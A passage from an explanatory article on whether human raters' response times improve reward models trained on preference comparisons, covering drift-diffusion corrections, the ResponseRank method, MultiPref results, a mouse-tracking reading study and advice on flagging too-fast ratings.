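Suppose the true difference is 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the predicted time is 0.6, the simple method gives 0.964/0.6, or 1.61. If the rough estimate r₀ is 1.8, the corrected method gives (0.964 + 0.118 × 1.8)/0.6, or 1.96. The predicted time was 24 percent too high and the rough estimate 10 percent too low, but the result is off by only 2 percent because its error depends on the product of those two errors. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality.

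Sawarni and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method learns about as fast as one that knows the true mean times. They also prove that, for reward models that are linear in the features of a response, it is never less precise than training on choices alone. Their variance formulas imply that one timed choice would be worth exactly one untimed choice if every comparison had a μ of 0, about 1.2 if every μ were 0.5, and 6.8 if every μ were 2. The gain is large at a μ of 2 because nearly everyone makes the same choice, so further untimed choices add little information.

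All the tests used simulated raters. In one, the researchers took images from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 examples of computer-generated pictures, and used an existing scoring model to supply the "true" rewards. They then generated the choices and times from the drift-diffusion model. The corrected method estimated rewards more accurately than training on choices alone, as expected when the times follow the model the method assumes. These tests can't show whether people who compare responses behave as the drift-diffusion model predicts.

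The correction also matters less for picking the better option than for measuring rewards. In a test with 2,000 simulated comparisons and very cautious raters (a = 2.5), the mean squared error was 20.2 with choices alone, 13.2 with the simple method and 10.1 with the corrected one. Regret, the reward lost by picking the worse option, was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309, so most of the reduction in regret came from using time at all.

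### Reading time

The time that software records includes both reading and deciding. If reading takes time s, the ratio becomes mean choice/(s + mean decision time), which no longer equals μ/a. The next table shows what happens when two comparisons take equally long to read.

| Reading time | Ratio when μ is 0.5 | Ratio when μ is 2 | Second ratio divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
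| 1 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.176 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 2.1 |

The stronger preference should look four times as strong as the weaker one. As reading time grows, this ratio falls towards 2.1, which is what the mean choices give without any timing data. Unequal reading times can even reverse the order, making a strong preference between two long texts (0.047) look weaker than a slight preference between two short ones (0.078).

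A developer could estimate the reading time and subtract it. Sawarni and colleagues argue that their method is not very sensitive to mistakes in this estimate, but the argument seems to fail when the same mistake affects every recorded time. If the developer subtracts 0.1 too little, the recorded times and the predicted mean are both 0.1 too long, so the difference between them, which determines the correction, doesn't change. When μ is 0.5, the resulting estimate of μ is 0.462/1.024, or 0.45, about 10 percent too low. Subtracting 0.2 too little makes it 18 percent too low. The error grows roughly in proportion to the mistake, and for long responses a mistake of several seconds could easily exceed the whole decision time.

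#### Choices between foods

The time real people took to choose has helped to predict their choices in a task with hardly anything to read. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used an existing dataset in which 42 people chose between pairs of foods and received one food from their chosen pair at random. The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, with or without the time each one took. They tested it on people whose choices weren't in the training data.

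| Earlier choices shown | Accuracy without times | Accuracy with times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This is better evidence than a simulation, though it comes from 42 people. The model also used each person's own scores for the foods, which a developer wouldn't have for two new chatbot responses. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. Their theory also averages the choices and times of many people with identical preferences, but a typical preference dataset has one rating per comparison.

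### Ranking comparisons by speed

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, assumes only that, among similar comparisons judged by the same rater, quicker choices tend to reflect stronger preferences. This is a weaker assumption than converting seconds into a reward difference would require. The method never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's, and it uses only the order of the times, so one very long pause has no more effect than any other slowest time.

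The method works as follows:

1. Group the comparisons by rater and, if useful, by text length.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the quickest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary comparison with a score gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking.
4. Train the reward model to make these rankings as probable as possible.

The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, gives the probability of a ranking. Each comparison has a gap, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model fills the ranking from the top down, and the probability that a comparison takes the next place is its exp(gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over all comparisons not yet placed.

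Suppose a group contains one quick choice and one slow one. If the reward model gives the quick one a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the probability of the ranking is

7.39/(7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72/(2.72 + 1) = 0.49

With the gaps swapped, it is 0.22. Training therefore favors a larger gap for the quicker choice. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss would be the same for both arrangements. The imaginary comparison keeps the gaps positive, so the model still learns which response won. If a group contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so a developer can mix timed and untimed data.

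#### Simulated raters

The first tests used simulated datasets of 50 training comparisons each, with five groups representing raters of different speeds. The researchers generated choices and response times in three ways and repeated each test 100 times. The table shows the share of new comparisons on which the reward model picked the better option.

| How the simulated raters behaved | Choices only | Times ranked within each rater | Times ranked across raters | Shuffled times |
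|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise in choices or times | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% | 69.0% |
| Noisy choices, with times generated separately | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% | 67.3% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% | 67.2% |

ResponseRank needed 61 to 83 percent of the data to match a model trained on choices alone, depending on how the raters behaved. It also learned the sizes of the preferences better. The correlation between true and predicted sizes, ignoring which option won, rose from 0.53 to 0.68 for the noisy raters and from 0.50 to 0.56 for the drift-diffusion raters.

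Accuracy rose by only 1.4 points with the drift-diffusion model, the most realistic of the three. Ranking times across raters of different speeds did worse than ignoring time, so a developer who doesn't know which rater made which choice shouldn't use this method with raw times.

#### The test on MultiPref

MultiPref records how long each rater spent on each comparison, so Kaufmann and colleagues could try the method on real ratings of chatbot responses. They picked one of the four ratings at random for each comparison, dropped ties, and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 3.1. They ranked comparisons by response time in pairs, where both comparisons came from the same rater and the same one of eight length groups. They repeated the experiment 30 times with different training and test sets.

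They also tried other signs of a strong preference in place of time, such as whether the rater called the preference slight or clear and whether all four raters agreed. As a control, they ranked comparisons randomly. The scores below are from RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on prompts from outside MultiPref.

| Basis for the ranking | RewardBench 2 score | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
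| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% | ±1.0 |
| Response time | 47.2% | ±2.0 |
| Random order | 47.7% | ±1.7 |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | ±1.2 |
| Agreement among four raters | 55.6% | ±0.9 |

Response time did no better than random order, and using it lowered the score by 5.4 points compared with ignoring it. Agreement added 3.0 points, and stated strength added 0.6 points, though the gain from stated strength could easily be chance (p = 0.414).

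On test comparisons from MultiPref itself, the model trained with response times scored 72.4 percent, against 70.9 percent for Bradley-Terry, but the times don't seem to explain the gain. A model trained with the comparisons ranked in random order scored 72.2 percent, and Bradley-Terry reached 74.2 percent when training stopped after two passes through the data instead of three. The ranking loss seems to limit overfitting whatever the order of the comparisons.

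The result for agreement is encouraging for developers who already have several ratings per comparison, but it doesn't justify buying them. The model trained with agreement matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer comparisons, but each comparison had four ratings, so it used about 2.8 times as many ratings in total. The way the model used the agreement scores also mattered. When the researchers used them as soft labels in the Bradley-Terry loss, the gain was only 0.5 points and could have been chance.

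A ranking method can lose its advantage if the signal is poor. When half of the agreement scores were shuffled, full rankings did worse than Bradley-Terry, but rankings of only two comparisons were affected much less. The researchers therefore ranked response times in pairs. The form offered only two grades for stated strength, so about a third of the comparisons had no partner with a different grade. For those comparisons, the method reduced to Bradley-Terry.

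The researchers also tested the method on simulated robots and a driving game, using known differences in reward to measure preference strength. The method generally produced better reward models, but with five runs per setting, many of the differences in results were within the margin of error. These tests concern preference strength in general and add no evidence about human response times.

#### Why time failed on MultiPref

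Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that the rating form affected the recorded times. MultiPref's raters also judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness separately, stated how strong their preference was and gave reasons. The recorded time includes all of these steps, so someone with a firm preference might choose in seconds and then spend two minutes explaining it.

The correlations fit this explanation, but they fit others too. For a typical rater, time spent on a comparison had a correlation of 0.47 with text length and only -0.08 with agreement among the four raters. Among texts of similar length, the correlation with agreement weakened to -0.05. Length therefore explained part of the small link between speed and agreement, because raters spent longer on long texts and agreed slightly less about them.

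Agreement is also an imperfect measure of how strongly one person prefers a response, because people with firm, opposite tastes will disagree. A researcher could instead check whether MultiPref's raters were quicker when they themselves reported a clear preference. If they weren't, the time data would look poor for reasons other than differences in taste.

### What raters read before choosing

The total time a rater takes on a comparison doesn't show how the rater spent it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded reading directly by blurring the text on the screen and having raters move the mouse over words to reveal them. This method gives similar results to eye tracking without the special equipment.

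The researchers took 1,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, after excluding the longest tenth. Three people judged each comparison, and the software randomly placed the responses on the left or right. The 300 participants were native English speakers recruited through Prolific, each paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons. The comparisons averaged 356 words, including the prompt.

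In 54 percent of the ratings, the rater went back to at least one part of the text after leaving it. A visit had to last at least a second to count.

| Part of the comparison | Ratings in which the rater went back to it |
|---|---|
| Chosen response | 38.4% |
| Prompt | 26.1% |
| Rejected response | 25.4% |

When raters reread something, the last part they returned to was the chosen response 74 percent of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a final check before answering. Some of these returns may instead have happened because the answer buttons were next to the responses, if that was the layout, and raters had to move the mouse back towards the one they chose. The one-second rule should exclude most quick passes, though. Raters reread about as often when the two responses were similar in meaning as when they were different, which is surprising if rereading is mainly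 a sign of a close choice.

Raters who reread tended to agree more with each other, while longer reading times and more movement between the parts went with lower agreement. Total time includes both rereading and slower reading, which could be another reason why time alone predicted so little in MultiPref. The study doesn't show that rereading improves labels, since careful people may both reread more and judge better. Telling raters to read everything twice might therefore raise costs without improving the labels.

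Raters also tended to skip the later parts of responses, so several could miss the same error near the end. A developer could check for this by placing known errors near the start of some responses and near the end of others.

The blurred screen probably changed how people read, because reading this way is slower than usual and participants knew that the software was tracking their mouse. The reading patterns may therefore show the order in which raters look at things more reliably than the time they would take on a normal form.

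### Using recorded times

For now, the most defensible use of rating times is to flag ratings made too quickly for the rater to have read the text. A rater who spent five seconds on a 356-word comparison would have had to read over 4,000 words a minute. The minimum time should depend on the length of the text, because five seconds may be enough for two one-line replies.

A flagged rating can still be sound, because a rater doesn't need to finish a response that is gibberish or in the wrong language. Suppose 5 percent of ratings are careless, and 90 percent of those fall below the limit, along with 3 percent of the careful ones. About 61 percent of the flagged ratings would be careless, and the rest would be sound choices on obvious comparisons. Accidents can also produce very fast ratings. de Langis and colleagues excluded the 1.9 percent of ratings in which people had viewed less than a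 tenth of the words, and noted that participants who clicked ahead by mistake couldn't go back. Showing a flagged comparison to the rater again is therefore better than deleting the rating automatically.

Patterns across many ratings are more informative than a single time. Most careful raters should take longer over longer texts, so someone whose times are unrelated to length may not be reading. The typical correlation between time and length in MultiPref was 0.47. If careful raters had that correlation, about 45 ratings would distinguish one of them from a rater with no correlation, with a 5 percent risk of error in either direction. Real raters vary, and some good ones skim, so the developer should confirm any suspicion with repeated comparisons or questions with known answers. Raters who learn about a minimum time can also wait before clicking.

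These checks rest on reading speed and common sense. None of the studies discussed here tested whether removing fast ratings improves a reward model. Giving fast ratings extra weight or treating slow ones as doubtful has even less support, since the only test on real ratings of chatbot responses found that ordering them by time did no better than random order.

That test might have had a different result with a simpler form. To find out, a developer could record when the responses appear, when the rater chooses and when the rater submits the rest of the form, so that time spent choosing is separate from time spent explaining. A random half of the comparisons could ask only for a choice. If speed predicts a rater's second answer to the same comparison only in that half, the extra questions probably caused the original result. If speed doesn't predict the second answer in either half, the problem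 is more likely to be reading time, which a shorter form won't solve.
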